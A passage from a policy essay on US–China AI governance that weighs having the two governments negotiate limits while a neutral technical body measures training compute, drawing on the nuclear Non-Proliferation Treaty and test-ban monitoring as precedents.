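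*International Agreements on AI Safety* goes further and proposes giving a network of AI institutes the authority to pause development when the risks were unacceptable. Experts would make the decision, but they would still work for governments, and a pause could cost a rival country's companies far more than their own country's. China would have to join the network first, and the institutes would then need a rule for settling disagreements between the American and Chinese members.

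### Bargaining first and measuring afterwards

Alternatively, the United States and China could settle the terms themselves and ask a technical body to measure compliance. The two governments would decide what to limit, who bears the costs and what happens after a violation. The body would apply the agreed method and report a number.

The first half of this plan has barely begun. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. The later summits produced an incident channel and a promise of guardrails, but nothing that a technical body could measure yet.

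Nuclear diplomacy offers a precedent for dividing the work. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the article on inspections left blank. By January 1968 they had agreed to assign inspections to the existing International Atomic Energy Agency. A committee open to all the agency's members worked out the detailed inspection rules after the treaty took effect in 1970.

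This shows that two rivals can write an agreement and leave much of the measurement to an international body. But the treaty required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, so the superpowers did not have to accept the system they had designed. An AI agreement would need inspections mainly in the United States and China.

The organisation that monitors nuclear tests is a more useful model in this respect. It was set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 and collects readings from stations around the world, including some in the United States, Russia and China. It sends every member the same data but leaves governments to decide whether an explosion was nuclear. The treaty has never entered into force, yet the stations detected all six of North Korea's announced tests.

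Separating the measurement from the verdict gives governments less reason to pressure the staff. Some pressure remains, because a measurement can make one verdict hard to avoid, and people may then dispute the measurement, as they did with the size of Soviet nuclear tests.

The two governments would therefore have to agree on how to measure training compute as well as on the limit. Suppose they require reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but do not specify whether later training counts. Some models would exceed the limit only if later training were included, so the measuring body would be deciding which companies the agreement covered. The losing government could fairly call that decision political.

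Negotiators cannot foresee every such question, since developers keep inventing new ways to train models. They could require the body to send new questions back to the two governments and apply a default rule until the governments answered. If the default counted all doubtful compute, the state whose companies used the new method would want a quick answer, while its rival might prefer to wait. If the governments missed a deadline, an arbitrator both had chosen in advance could decide, which would limit the advantage of waiting.

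Other countries may object that they had no part in the bargain. When WAICO launched, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brookings (2026), whose researchers have run unofficial talks with Tsinghua since 2019, argues that reducing the risks will require both US–China dialogue and work through international institutions.

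The measuring body could have equal numbers of American and Chinese testers, alongside staff from third countries that both governments accept. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it has already led joint tests. The ISO/IEC committee could publish the counting method once the two powers agreed on it, and the UN panel could review whether the method still measured the danger. None of these bodies would have to decide how much either power should give up.

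The two powers might also agree on a limit too loose to constrain either of them, and the measuring body would then report full compliance with a rule that had no effect. If the body published its measurements, other governments and scientists could at least see how far the limit was above what developers were actually doing. But the two powers would have to agree to publication too, and each might prefer to keep both sets of figures secret from everyone else.
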